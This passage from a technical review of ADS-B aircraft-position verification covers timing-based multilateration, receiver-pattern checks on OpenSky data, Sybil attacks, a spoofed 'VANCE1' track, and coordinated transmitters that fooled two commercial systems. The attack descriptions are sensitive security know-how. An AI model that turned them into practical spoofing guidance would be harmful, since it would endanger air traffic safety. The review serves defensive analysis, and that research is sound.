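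In 8,000 simulated flights, where the true positions were known, RefTrack did worst in 180-degree turns, holding patterns, S-curves and changes of speed, and its errors grew as more of the reported positions went missing. On a real flight from Dubai to San Francisco that broadcast a wavy false track for much of the journey, RefTrack's estimate ended in the right area but not exactly at the airport. That would be accurate enough to expose an error of hundreds of miles, but not to guide a landing.

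All these accuracy figures come from the operator, Aireon. PNT Labs is a separate organisation, but Aireon supplied the data for its case studies. Those studies show that the check can catch large false displacements, but the white paper does not report how many spoofed flights the check missed or how many healthy ones it flagged.

### When the receivers also depend on GPS

Ground stations that set their clocks by GPS rely on the same system as the aircraft they check. If false signals make one station's clock 20 µs fast, every time difference involving that station is wrong by the equivalent of 6 km, and aircraft reporting their true positions appear to be reporting false ones. The error cancels if the signals shift every station's clock by the same amount.

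Clock errors could also hide a false position, but only if they happened to match its effect on the arrival times. Accidental interference is unlikely to produce such a match for many aircraft at once, and is more likely to cause false alarms or leave controllers without a usable check.

Aircraft and ground stations don't always lose GPS together. An interfering transmitter on the ground 200 km away is in direct view of an airliner at 35,000 feet but below the horizon for a ground station. Their shared dependence on GPS matters most where stations are close to the source of the interference, and controllers there particularly need the check.

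A station that detects the interference can ignore GPS and rely on its own clock, but only briefly if the clock is cheap. In the simulations in *Wide-area Multilateration Airspace Surveillance*, clocks based on a €10 component drifted apart by up to about 4 µs in half an hour. A radio signal travels 1.2 km in 4 µs.

That paper's method solves for clock errors and aircraft positions together, so the stations don't need GPS time. The simulations used real flight paths from half an hour of OpenSky data, but the messages and their arrival times were artificial, and no messages were lost by colliding with each other. Giving the stations perfect clocks did not improve the accuracy much, which is encouraging for the method, but a trial with real receivers would be a harder test.

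The method still depends indirectly on GPS because it starts from reported positions. Its 2 µs allowance for false reports is equivalent to only 600 m, while PNT Labs cites spoofed aircraft displaced by tens or even hundreds of nautical miles, and cases where several aircraft broadcast the same false coordinates. The simulation tested a much milder problem, with random errors of a few hundred metres in the starting positions. A system that was running before the spoofing began would be less vulnerable, since it would already have good clock estimates.

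Adding reported positions to the calculation after the start also reduced the number of large errors, especially when the stations were in cities instead of on a regular grid. But this makes the check more dependent on the reports it is supposed to test.

Aireon gets the time and the satellites' positions from Iridium, so it does not depend on the ground stations' clocks. RefTrack leaves out any satellite whose timing is uncertain by more than 67 ns, or about 20 m at the speed of light. Sirigu and colleagues do not say whether Iridium's time comes from GPS. If it does, this check also shares a dependence on GPS with the aircraft.

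### Finding the error and finding the fault

A residual equivalent to 5 km looks the same whether someone has forged the message or false satellite signals have misled the aircraft. Controllers can disregard an invented aircraft, but a deceived one is flying somewhere other than where the screen shows it, and they have to keep other traffic clear of it. Sirigu and colleagues suggest using their estimates to eliminate false tracks like the one over Kazakhstan, but this is safe only if controllers still know where the real aircraft is.

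If the calculated position of the transmitter continues the aircraft's earlier flight path, deception of the aircraft is a more likely explanation than a forged broadcast from the ground. A fall in the reliability ratings just before the false positions is another sign of deception, which Sirigu and colleagues have seen in real spoofing. A valid signature would make forgery by an outsider very unlikely, but it couldn't distinguish a deceived aircraft from one with faulty equipment or a dishonest operator.

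PNT Labs lists the flight management system, the inertial reference system and the cockpit clocks among the equipment that spoofing can affect. A pilot who is asked for the aircraft's position and reads it from the cockpit display may therefore give the same wrong position that the aircraft is broadcasting.

When a deceived aircraft broadcasts conflicting positions within a short time, a surveillance system may interpret them as separate aircraft using the same identifier. PNT Labs reports that this has happened widely around the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea. An investigator who suspected an impostor in such a case would be looking for a second aircraft that doesn't exist.

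## Checking which receivers heard the message

Timing checks need accurate clocks, many of which get their time from GPS. *Trust the Crowd* (Jansen, Niu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that ignores arrival times and uses only the list of receivers that picked up each message. If a message gives a position over Hamburg and only receivers in southern Spain report hearing it, something is wrong.

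The data came from the OpenSky Network. On 15 February 2020, 729 of its receivers reported about 133 million messages from aircraft over Europe. The network already collects this information, so nobody would have to modify an aircraft or a receiver, or certify new equipment, which takes a long time in aviation.

### Four tests

The system first checks that each value in a message is possible. It rejects an altitude above 20,000 m, a speed above 1,200 km/h, or a climb or descent faster than 50 m per second. It can also look up the aircraft's identifier and call sign in lists of those in use. A false report with plausible values still passes these checks.

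The system then compares the message with the last one from the same aircraft. In one second, the position may change by up to 500 m, the altitude by 100 m, the heading by 10 degrees and the speed by 25 km/h. If messages are missing, the limits grow with the length of the gap. This should catch a sudden jump in an aircraft's reported position, but not a reported track that bends away gradually.

The system then tests whether the reported quantities agree with each other. It uses the reported speed and heading to predict the next position, allowing an error of 100 m, and similarly compares altitude with rate of climb. If an aircraft reports that it is on the ground, its altitude must be no more than 1,707 m, the elevation of Samedan in Switzerland, Europe's highest airport.

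In simulations, this agreement test consistently caught aircraft with false GPS positions. But the simulations changed only the positions and left the reported speed and heading alone. A GPS receiver also calculates speed and direction, so real spoofing may change all three together, and they would still agree.

These three tests use only what the sender supplies, apart from the lists of identifiers and call signs. Jansen and colleagues assume that an attacker who writes whole messages can pass them all. The remaining test is a cross-check because it uses the list of receivers that heard the message, which the sender doesn't supply. The researchers divided European airspace into 232,139 squares, each about 10 km wide, and used the day's messages to find out which receivers hear aircraft in each square. For every message, they wrote a row of 729 digits, with 1 for each receiver that heard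 it and 0 for each that didn't.

Suppose six receivers are near one of these squares. A, B, C and D hear most messages from it, while E and F are farther east and rarely do. The table shows what they might report for four messages that all give a position in that square.

| Source of the message | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
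| Deceived aircraft, far to the east | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forged broadcast within range of B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Record planted by the operator of D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Receiver C missed the genuine message, which is normal. Receivers lose between 10 and 75 per cent of messages, depending on distance, obstacles and how crowded the airspace is, so no fixed rule can list the receivers that must hear a message. The researchers instead used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether receiver B heard the message. They trained the trees separately for each square, on genuine messages and at least as many simulated false ones.

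### Silence as evidence

Missing reports, the zeros in the table, matter as much as the ones. An attacker can make some receivers report an aircraft that doesn't exist, but receivers the attacker hasn't reached won't report it. One missing report is weak evidence of a fake aircraft because receivers also miss many real messages. The evidence gets stronger with more receivers and messages.

Suppose three honest receivers cover the reported position of an invented aircraft, and each normally misses 75 per cent of messages, the worst rate in that range. The chance that all three miss one genuine message is 0.75³, or 42 per cent, but the chance that all three miss 20 in a row is about 1 in 31 million. Ten receivers that each miss half the messages would all miss the same message only once in 1,024 times.

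This calculation assumes that receivers miss messages independently. A receiver with no power misses everything, so its failure to report an aircraft is evidence only if it is still reporting others nearby. Receivers also join and leave the network, which changes the normal patterns, so Jansen and colleagues suggest retraining the system regularly.

In the simulations of forged broadcasts, the share of messages that looked genuine fell almost as soon as the attack began. Forgeries were hardest to recognise when they reached several, but not all, of the receivers in an area. A forgery that reached every receiver was easier to spot, probably because at least one receiver usually misses a genuine message.

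The method doesn't need the receivers' locations, because it uses the messages each receiver has already reported to infer what that receiver can hear. A wrongly registered location, which can cause errors in a timing check, therefore doesn't affect this method.

But those messages contain positions that aircraft reported themselves, so the check isn't fully independent of the claims it tests. Jansen and colleagues treated the whole day's data as genuine. They examined it and found nothing wrong, but acknowledge that they can't rule out errors or attacks. If an attacker had been active that day, the system might have learned to treat the resulting patterns as normal. Each regular retraining would carry the same risk.

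### Detecting a deceived aircraft

The researchers simulated false satellite signals by altering real 75-minute flight tracks. They left the first 15 minutes unchanged, then turned the reported track away from the real one by 1 to 45 degrees. They kept the list of receivers that heard each message the same, because an aircraft misled by false signals still transmits from its real position.

The test used 1,000 tracks that were not in the training data. It included only tracks for which the network had recorded at least half the messages, which favours places with good coverage. The system gave each track a running score, the share of recent messages that the decision trees classified as genuine, and raised an alarm when the score fell below a threshold.

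The table gives the results for scores covering the previous five minutes. The paper doesn't report how far off track the aircraft were when the system detected them, so the distances in the last column are calculated from the delays, assuming an aircraft flies straight at 800 km/h.

| Change of direction | Detected within an hour | Median delay | Distance off track by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 65.0% | 42 minutes | 10 km |
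| 2° | 85.0% | 27 minutes | 12 km |
| 5° | 96.2% | 17 minutes | 19 km |
| 10° | 98.7% | 11 minutes | 25 km |
| 20° | 99.0% | 8 minutes | 37 km |
| 45° | 99.5% | 6 minutes | 59 km |

The system detected over 96 per cent of deviations of 5 degrees or more, but typically only once the reported position was wrong by about 20 km or more. The reception test is much less sensitive than the timing check on Dutch data, which could reliably detect a shift of 1.5 km. However, the reception test could still catch the displacements of tens or hundreds of nautical miles that PNT Labs describes.

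Part of the delay comes from the size of the squares. While the true and reported positions are in the same square, both have the same expected set of receivers, so the test can't distinguish them. Smaller squares would help in principle, but each would contain fewer messages for learning the normal pattern. Jansen and colleagues tried other sizes and settled on 10 km as a compromise.

Averaging also causes delay, because genuine messages from before the attack keep the score up for a while. But it prevents a few misclassified messages from triggering an alarm. A 15-minute average increased detection of 1-degree deviations from 65 to 77 per cent, but it slowed detection of the sharpest turns by almost three minutes.

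The researchers repeated the evaluation with data from 17 February, a colder and rainier day. Using the five-minute average, they detected 97 per cent of the 5-degree deviations, with a median delay of about 13 minutes. The result therefore doesn't depend on one day's weather or flight paths, although the network of receivers was almost the same on both days.

### The false-alarm rate of zero

Jansen and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of zero for every setting. They set the threshold at the lowest score that any of the 1,000 test tracks reached without an attack, so none of those tracks could fall below it and trigger a false alarm. They acknowledge that the rate is zero by design and that this doesn't rule out false alarms on other flights.

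The way the threshold was chosen gives a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate for new flights. If another genuine track comes from the same kind of traffic, the chance that it scores lower than all 1,000 tracks used to set the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. This is close to the 0.08 per cent that Baege and colleagues measured for their timing system. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a network that handles 1,000 tracks an hour would have about one false alarm an hour.

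The actual false-alarm rate could be higher. If the detection rates came from exactly 1,000 tracks, each would be a multiple of 0.1 per cent, but the paper gives figures such as 64.98 and 96.19 per cent. The first day's figures fit a sample of about 394 tracks much better. If the threshold also came from that smaller sample, the same estimate gives two or three false alarms an hour.

The second day's data doesn't settle this, because the researchers repeated the same steps, apparently including the choice of threshold. A better test would set the threshold on one day and count the false alarms on another. The researchers note that accepting some false alarms would make detection much faster, so the delays in the table are partly due to the strict threshold.

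They also tried to identify the type of attack. Half an hour into each simulated attack, the system correctly identified 85.4 per cent of forged tracks. It classified 10.4 per cent as deceived aircraft and 4.2 per cent as normal flights. When the aircraft was real but its reported track was 20 degrees off, the system was right in 78.5 per cent of cases. It classified 13.9 per cent as normal flights and 7.6 per cent as forged. I would worry most about the real aircraft classified as forged, because a controller who trusted the result might ignore them.

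### An operator who controls many receivers

In a Sybil attack, one person joins a network under many identities to outweigh its honest members. OpenSky is vulnerable to this because volunteers can join anonymously and the network doesn't issue them certificates. An attacker could run many receivers and have them all report an aircraft that doesn't exist.

Jansen and colleagues simulated one attacker with a single receiver and another with as many receivers as there were honest ones in the area. The attackers' receivers behaved normally during training, so the system learned what normal reception looks like partly from them. In both cases, the score still fell as soon as those receivers began to report the invented aircraft.

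The attack fails because the system compares the whole pattern of which receivers heard the message with earlier patterns. It is very unusual for ten working receivers to miss every message that ten others in the same area hear. The attacker controls only the dishonest receivers, so it cannot make the honest ones report the aircraft too. If the system took a vote instead, ten dishonest receivers could tie with ten honest ones.

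The researchers require at least three honest receivers in the area. More false messages passed when only three receivers covered a place than when 10, 30 or 50 did. They didn't simulate attackers with more receivers than the honest operators, so they didn't test how well a small honest minority would do. If the attacker controls every receiver in an area, the method provides no protection, because enough colluding receivers can produce any pattern.

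It also assumes that an attacker cannot submit reports in the name of someone else's receiver. If that were possible, the attacker could fill in the missing reports, so the network has to prevent it by other means.

The method also depends on keeping the receivers' locations secret when it is used to detect forged broadcasts. Jansen and colleagues argue that an attacker who does not know the locations could not choose which receivers pick up a message, even if the attacker understands the system. They accept that the method would fail against an attacker who could choose the receivers. A network that publishes a precise map of its receivers would therefore lose some of this protection.

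After a Sybil attack, the operator is supposed to disconnect every receiver that reported the invented aircraft. After a forged broadcast, the receivers that reported it may be honest, and the operator can reconnect them once the attack is over. But the last two rows of the first table suggest that both attacks can leave the same pattern, in which one receiver reports the aircraft and its neighbours don't. The published error rates cover forged broadcasts and deceived aircraft, but not how often forged broadcasts and Sybil attacks are confused with each other, so it is hard to know how often an operator would expel honest volunteers.

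### Where there are enough receivers

On 15 February 2020, an area equal to 63 per cent of Europe's surface was within range of at least three OpenSky receivers. The share was 48 per cent for at least five receivers, 31 per cent for at least ten, and only 6 per cent for at least 50. Coverage was densest in central Europe, and the open sea had none. These figures count all receivers, so if an attacker ran some of them, the area covered by at least three receivers outside the attacker's control would be smaller.

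Darabseh, AlKhzaimi and Pöpper (2020), in *MAVPro*, counted how many receivers heard each message worldwide during five minutes on 20 February 2020.

| Receivers that heard the message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| One | 31% |
| Two | 15% |
| Three | 10% |
| Four or more | 44% |

Multilateration normally needs four receivers, so by this count it could check fewer than half the messages. In a separate comparison of regions in the same paper, the share is about 30 per cent.

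Unlike a timing check, the reception test can sometimes use a message that only one receiver heard. The test depends on how many receivers cover the reported position, including any that did not hear the message.

Where there is only one receiver, Darabseh and colleagues propose comparing each report with the usual routes between two airports and with the aircraft's last trusted position. This allows checks in many more places, but with less independent evidence. The trusted positions come from multilateration where it is available, and otherwise from assuming that nobody was attacking when the system started. The paper considers an attacker who keeps false positions close to the expected route and changes them gradually.

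*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* notes that checks based on radio reception depend heavily on the number and location of receivers. It also finds few independent public trials of how well ADS-B would withstand attacks in crowded city airspace. Results from airliners over central Europe may not carry over to air taxis flying low between buildings, where fewer receivers would have a clear line of sight to them.

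### A false Air Force One over Florida

Early on 28 January 2026, the flight-tracking site ADS-B Exchange showed a US presidential aircraft with the call sign VANCE1 over Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's estate in Florida. Over about two hours, its track drew a chubby-cheeked caricature of Vice President J.D. Vance. The site colours tracks by altitude, and the altitudes in the picture were between 20,000 and 50,000 feet, according to posts collected in Know Your Meme's *Air Force One J.D. Vance Meme Spoof*. The reported speed was 80 knots, implausibly slow for a Boeing 747.

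Fan (2026) reported in *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States* that no such flight had taken place. He wrote that someone had "likely" fed false data into the network through a ground receiver set-up, but he didn't quote a statement from ADS-B Exchange or say how he reached this view.

In wubin's forum thread, *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance*, users reported that the track was missing from Flightradar24 and four other tracking sites. Volunteers often send their data to several sites at once, and one user pointed out that several receivers in that part of Florida would have picked up a real broadcast. The users inferred that someone had sent the data to ADS-B Exchange over the internet without transmitting anything by radio.

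I think this is probably right, but it is an inference. The other sites might have received the messages and filtered them out, or a weak broadcast might have reached only one receiver, whose owner sent data only to ADS-B Exchange. Know Your Meme also reproduces a claim that someone used radio transmitters on the ground, but the post includes no evidence that anyone received their signals.

A second drawing appeared the next day, this time using the identifiers of both presidential 747s. A user in wubin's thread reported that the site had blocked access to the track histories of the aircraft involved.

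VANCE1's speed and altitude would have passed the range test that Jansen and colleagues use. Eighty knots is 148 km/h, well below their upper limit of 1,200 km/h, and 50,000 feet is about 15,200 m, below their limit of 20,000 m. A minimum flying speed for each type of aircraft would have flagged the speed as suspicious. The call sign might also have failed a check against call signs in use.

Someone who knew the aircraft's history would also have had reason to doubt the track before it formed a recognisable picture. According to a user in the thread, all the site's earlier tracks of this 747 had come from multilateration, and this was the first to use ADS-B positions.

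If the data did go straight to the site, VANCE1 was a planted record, which a timing check can't expose. The reception test would have been better suited. ADS-B Exchange's *Media Kit* describes a network of over 20,000 receivers, and those near Mar-a-Lago that were uploading real data would have picked up no signal from VANCE1. Another user in the thread suggested a simple version of this test, flagging any odd track that only one contributor had uploaded from an area with many receivers.

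## Coordinated transmitters that satisfy the timing check

The timing checks described so far work because a false broadcast comes from a single place. Several coordinated transmitters can defeat them. If each receiver gets the message at the time expected for the reported position, the time differences of arrival (TDOAs) match that position and the residuals look like those of an aircraft reporting its true position.

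*Investigation of Multi-device Location Spoofing Attacks on Air Traffic Control* (Moser, Leu and colleagues, 2016) showed that coordinated transmitters could satisfy the OpenSky Network's multilateration check. The timing errors of the false signals were indistinguishable from those of genuine aircraft, so a stricter threshold would have rejected genuine aircraft as readily as false ones.

OpenSky is a volunteer network, so this left open how well the systems sold to air traffic authorities would do.

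### Tests on two commercial systems

Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration*, tested two commercial systems. They installed nine ground stations at five sites around an airport, five stations from one manufacturer and four from the other. They kept the false signals inside shielded enclosures to avoid broadcasting invented aircraft over a real airport, but the stations could still pick up real traffic. The paper identifies the manufacturers only as A and B because a fix will take time.

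The 2016 approach failed against both systems, which surprised the researchers. Besides ADS-B reports, the systems used other evidence from each aircraft, which the invented aircraft didn't supply. System A didn't use ADS-B reports in its timing calculations.

This protection failed when the coordinated signals also imitated the further evidence, and both systems accepted aircraft that did not exist. The further evidence, too, reaches the ground as unauthenticated radio signals, so it was not an independent channel and stopped only an attacker who had not planned for it.

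About 80 per cent of the positions System A calculated were within 200 m of where the researchers wanted the invented aircraft to appear, as were about 90 per cent of System B's. System B's display gave an uncertainty of 300 to 500 m for its positions. This figure describes only how precisely the system has located something, so a controller might wrongly take it as a sign that a false position is reliable.

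The researchers then made the timing worse to see how much disagreement each system would tolerate. System B compares the calculated position with the reported one. It flagged the position as faulty once the disagreement reached about 1,500 ns (450 m) and discarded the calculation above 2,500 ns. System A makes no such comparison, and it still produced positions at 75,000 ns (22 km).

System B's limit is about ten times the typical TDOA error of 141 ns. It should catch poorly coordinated signals and a deceived aircraft that reports a position many kilometres from its real one. It didn't catch well-coordinated signals, and both manufacturers confirmed that they could not use TDOA to tell false messages from real ones.

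Both systems also accepted many invented aircraft at once. Senn and colleagues judge that a controller with only this display would find it very hard to pick out the real ones. System A's map also shows an aircraft's reported position whenever there is one, even if the system has calculated a position itself, so the controller would see the unchecked claim.

The enclosures made the attack easier by ensuring that each receiver picked up only the false signal meant for it. The researchers argue that signals reaching the wrong receivers would rarely be a problem outdoors, since receivers are usually far apart, but they didn't test this. They also knew where all nine stations were. Coordinated deception takes considerably more effort than a single false broadcast, and the researchers knew of no earlier success against a real multilateration system outside research.

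Baege and colleagues found no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing in eight months of OpenSky data. This is little reassurance about coordinated transmitters, because their check assumes an attacker with one transmitter, and well-coordinated signals could have passed it.

### A second track for a real aircraft

Senn and colleagues also tried to divert the track of a real aircraft by 15 degrees. This was much easier to notice than an invented aircraft, because the real aircraft was still sending its own signals, which conflicted with the false track.

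The first test used a false position from a single source. System B still calculated the aircraft's true position but no longer marked the aircraft as verified. This is the right response to a conflict, but it means a crude false broadcast can remove the mark from an aircraft that is reporting its position correctly. If this happened to many aircraft at once, controllers might start to ignore missing marks.

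When the transmitters were coordinated, the receivers picked up two sets of arrival times, each consistent with a different track. The "verified" mark disappeared as soon as the false signals reached the receivers, but the system couldn't determine which track was true. To hide the conflict, an attacker would also have to keep the receivers from picking up the real aircraft, which the researchers consider significantly harder.

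System A didn't smooth its tracks, so the aircraft appeared to jump between the two positions. System B used a Kalman filter, as Aireon's RefTrack does, which pulled its displayed track towards their average. Smoothing helps when errors fall randomly on either side of the true position, but here it could show the aircraft somewhere that neither set of signals supported. It also made the conflict less obvious than it was on System A. Two separate tracks and a warning would serve a controller better.

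### Evidence other than timing

Every radio transmits slightly off its intended frequency, by an amount that varies between devices. Receivers should therefore all find traces of the same device in a message from one aircraft, but traces of different devices if several transmitters are imitating it. Moser and colleagues built a detector that looks for these differences using the frequency offset and small irregularities in the signal's phase. It raised no false alarms and missed fewer than 1 per cent of the coordinated false signals.

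These results are much better than any timing threshold could achieve against the same signals. However, they depend on imperfections in particular radios, whereas the timing check depends on the speed of light. A defender should therefore expect the miss rate to vary with the attacker's equipment, and would need to keep measuring it.

Similarly, Manufacturer B later found that the false signals in the 2025 tests differed physically from those of real aircraft in ways other than timing, and it was able to identify them. The company and the researchers plan to develop countermeasures together.

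Manufacturer A plans to compare reported ADS-B positions with positions calculated from the aircraft's other signals, mainly to make the system more available. The comparison may catch mistakes and simple forgeries, but it would not stop the coordinated signals in the tests, because they imitated both kinds of evidence consistently.

A ground station could also check the direction a signal comes from, since a signal that arrives at the right time can still come from the wrong part of the sky. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), which covers the ways a phone can find its position, notes that defences usually need special hardware or complex algorithms. Measuring the direction of a satellite signal, for example, takes an array of antennas. A ground station has more room for one than a phone does.

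Primary radar would be a stronger check on an invented aircraft, because there is nothing in the air to reflect the radar signal. Senn and colleagues mention combining radar with ADS-B as an established way to verify reports, and they describe multilateration as replacing traditional radar in many countries. An authority that stops using primary radar loses a measurement that coordinated ADS-B signals cannot alter.

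### How many honest reports a defender needs

Suppose *n* sources report the same quantity, *q* of them agree on one false value, and the rest report the truth. The reports conflict whenever 0 < *q* < *n*, so a single honest report is enough to show that something is wrong. A defender who believes the majority and has no other information finds the truth only if *q* < *n*/2. If *q* = *n*, the reports all agree, so comparing them does not reveal the false value.

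With five sources, the possibilities are:

| False reports | Do the reports conflict? | What most sources report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | The truth |
| 1 or 2 | Yes | The truth |
| 3 or 4 | Yes | The falsehood |
| 5 | No | The falsehood |

The first and last rows look identical to the defender because all five sources agree in both. Their agreement is good evidence only if the defender has some other reason to think that at least one source was beyond the attacker's reach.

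Noticing a conflict therefore takes fewer sources than resolving it. A defender needs *q* + 1 sources to be sure of noticing up to *q* colluding sources, and 2*q* + 1 to outvote them. For three colluders, that means four sources to notice them and seven to outvote them.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the false sources agree with each other. Broken sensors are usually easier to outvote because they tend to give different wrong readings. If three of five sensors fail in three different ways, the two working ones still form the largest group. A vote that has worked well against faults for years may therefore be less reliable against a deliberate attack than its record suggests.

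It also treats every source as equally trustworthy. Someone who knows that one source is much harder to corrupt than the others can reasonably believe it over all of them. For example, if radar shows no aircraft where four other sources report one, the radar may well be right.

The invented aircraft in the 2025 tests belong in the table's last row. All the receivers worked properly and their operators were honest, but the attackers controlled what each one measured. Another receiver whose measurements they could control would have added one more false report. The diverted aircraft was a mixed case, because its own signals provided accurate evidence alongside the false track. The numbers of real and false messages were similar, so a vote would have been close to a tie.

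### Positions with no spare measurement

The counting rule applies to complete reports, such as a full position from each source, and a single arrival time is only part of such a report. With only the minimum of four arrival times, multilateration will usually find a position that fits all of them exactly, even if one is wrong. The residual is then zero because there is no extra measurement to check the position against.

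The flat map used earlier, where three receivers are the minimum, shows how this happens. The receivers are at A (0,0), B (60,0) and C (0,60). Suppose a transmitter at (30,20) sends a signal, which reaches A and B at the same time and C 46.5 µs later. If C records the arrival 10 µs late, the gap appears to be 56.5 µs, and the three times fit a transmitter at about (30,17.8). That is more than 2 km from the true position, but the fit is exact, so the times don't reveal the error.

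A fourth receiver, D, at (60,60) reveals the error. It is as far from the transmitter as C is, so it records the signal 46.5 µs after A. No position on the map fits all four times. But the defender still can't tell which receiver is wrong, because the times from A, B and D fit (30,20) exactly and those from A, B and C fit (30,17.8) exactly. With a fifth receiver in a suitable place, the defender could leave out each receiver in turn and find that the other four times fit a single position only when C is left out.

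In three dimensions, it takes five receivers to detect that one arrival time is wrong and six to identify which one, assuming good geometry and precise clocks. Volunteer networks often don't meet these requirements, as the Swiss data showed.

System B compares the calculated position with the reported one, a check that needs no spare arrival times. It works well when false satellite signals have misled an aircraft, but it doesn't help if the same attacker controls both the reported position and the arrival times.

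More than one honest receiver may also be necessary, because a single honest arrival time doesn't determine a position and might still fit a false one. The conflict is certain to show only when there are enough honest measurements to rule out the false position.

### The impossibility result

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that, under certain assumptions, no exchange of timed messages can securely verify a position against colluding adversaries. In the paper's model, a device claims to be at a point P, and several verifiers around it can send it challenges and time its replies. Whatever procedure they use, the verifiers can't distinguish an honest device at P from a group of colluders who are all elsewhere.

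In the proof, the colluders are between the verifiers and P. They receive each challenge before it would reach P, just early enough to share it and still reply on time. The verifiers therefore receive the same messages at the same times as they would from an honest device at P, so no analysis of these measurements can tell the two apart.

The theorem assumes that everyone knows where the verifiers are, and that the colluders have a private channel and can place themselves wherever they need to be. ERCIM News' *Position Based Quantum Cryptography* describes them as controlling all the space that honest players don't occupy. The theorem also assumes that position is the device's only credential, so the device has no secret key that the verifiers could check. The proof holds even if the colluders lack the computing power to break codes and don't outnumber the verifiers.

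A real attacker may be unable to meet these conditions, because the proof requires some colluders to be in the air between a ground station and the supposed aircraft. But ADS-B receivers only listen, so they are easier to deceive than verifiers that send unpredictable challenges, and the 2025 tests succeeded without such an arrangement.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the physical checks described above, because it allows the colluders to use perfect copies of the device. Real radios differ from one another, and the detector Moser and colleagues built relies on those differences.

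Chandran and colleagues note that the verifiers could also defend against coordinated transmitters by giving every legitimate device tamper-proof hardware containing a secret. The draft authentication scheme for aviation described at the start would have a similar effect, because an attacker without a valid key couldn't sign messages for an invented aircraft, however well the transmitters were coordinated. Signatures wouldn't catch a real aircraft deceived by false GPS signals, because its messages would be validly signed, but the timing check still could.

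Chandran and colleagues also found a way to verify position without keys, if the colluders can store only a limited amount of data. Their simplest version has two verifiers at either end of a line, with P between them:

1. The first verifier sends a very long stream of random data, and the second sends a short key that selects parts of it. They time these so that the stream and the key meet at P.
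2. A device at P uses the key to pick out the right parts as the stream passes, and immediately sends the answer to the first verifier.
3. The first verifier checks both the answer and its arrival time.

A colluder between the first verifier and P sees the stream before the key arrives and can't store all of it. A colluder on the other side of P has the key early but gets the stream too late to answer in time. They can't solve the problem by exchanging messages, because no message can travel faster than the key.

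In three dimensions the method uses four verifiers, and P must lie inside the tetrahedron they form. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2017) points out that the security proof needs a strong restriction on the adversaries in addition to limited storage. The method would also need aircraft equipment that can answer challenges almost instantly, so it could not protect existing ADS-B broadcasts. ERCIM News describes research into whether quantum communication could overcome the impossibility instead, and the answer also depends on what the colluders can share.

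### Hidden and moving receivers

An attacker can't choose the right arrival time for a receiver without knowing where it is. Čapkun, Rasmussen and colleagues base their defence on this in *Secure Location Verification with Hidden and Mobile Base Stations*. The defence can use radio or ultrasound, and either signal strength or travel time.

In one version, a mobile receiver sends a challenge from a known place, then moves to an undisclosed one to wait for the reply. The device being checked replies by radio and ultrasound at the same moment. The sound arrives later, and the gap gives the distance, as with lightning and thunder. A dishonest device could delay one of the two signals to fake a distance, but it would have to guess the receiver's new position to choose the right delay.

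Hiding the receivers' locations removes one assumption of the impossibility theorem. Chandran and colleagues report that such schemes still fail against several colluders in common settings where the device learns whether it passed the check. This is probably because each acceptance or rejection reveals something about where the receivers could be.

An air traffic authority should therefore keep the results of the check secret, as well as the receivers' positions. A public flight-tracking site can't easily do this, because anyone can see which aircraft it displays. The same concern applies to the reception test on OpenSky data, which also relied on concealed receivers.

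Main ground stations are hard to hide because, as Senn and colleagues point out, they usually stand in exposed places to get good coverage. An authority could still add a few inconspicuous receivers that check positions without helping to calculate them. If the false signals were designed only for the known stations, the hidden receivers would probably miss them or receive them at the wrong time.

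Moving receivers can help even when the attacker knows where every receiver is and where it will go. Schäfer, Nogueira and colleagues assume this in *Secure Location Verification* because they doubt that a moving receiver can stay untraceable. They prove that two receivers and two transmissions are enough to verify a claimed position if one receiver moves straight towards it and the other moves straight away from it, along a different line. The proof covers only one stationary sender.

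When the first receiver moves 20 m, the signal's path to it gets shorter by the full 20 m only if the transmitter is directly ahead. The path to the second receiver gets longer by the full distance it moves only if the transmitter is directly behind it. The receivers' lines of motion cross only at the claimed position, so a transmitter anywhere else fails at least one of the tests.

Often a receiver can't adjust its course to each claim. With three transmissions, two receivers moving at random ruled out every false position in only about 32 per cent of 10,000 simulated cases. A fixed pattern of turns, chosen without knowing the claimed position, raised this to about 93 per cent. Adding a third receiver or a fourth transmission to the random pattern ruled out every false position in all the simulated cases. *Secure Location Verification with a Mobile Receiver* (Baker and Martinovic, 2016)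 uses one fixed receiver and one moving one. Each new position of the moving receiver gives a different TDOA, so the pair gradually provides information that would otherwise require several receivers. Unlike the two moving receivers, however, this pair has to share precise timing.

These results don't automatically extend to coordinated transmitters, which can adapt to a receiver whose movement they know. Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) found in *GNSS-WASP* that coordinated transmitters could also defeat satellite navigation defences based on known distances between receivers or on unpredictable movement.

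### Checks over a moving track

The 2015 track check by Schäfer and colleagues assumes a single stationary transmitter. They concede that the check fails if an attacker can send independent signals to every receiver, but describe such attacks as very sophisticated because they need extremely accurate timing. The 2016 and 2025 experiments achieved that accuracy.

In an hour-long test by Senn and colleagues, the combined drift of the transmitters and receivers stayed within 150 ns, equivalent to about 45 m. System B's limit was ten times that, at 1,500 ns, so waiting an hour for the false signals to drift out of step would probably not have helped.

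The track check can also miss a false track from a single attacker, because it has to correct for clocks that run slightly fast or slow. Such a clock makes the timing error grow steadily. A false track can have the same effect if the distance to the receiver changes steadily, as it often does when an aircraft cruises in a straight line. The correction then removes the evidence of the false track along with the clock error.

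This made short tracks hard to judge. In the test based on real flights, a threshold loose enough to accept every genuine flight also accepted 2.4 per cent of false ones after 15 position reports. A threshold strict enough to reject every false flight rejected 39.3 per cent of genuine ones. Schäfer and colleagues suggest spreading the receivers evenly, limiting how large a clock correction the system accepts, or measuring the clocks in advance with trusted aircraft on less regular tracks.

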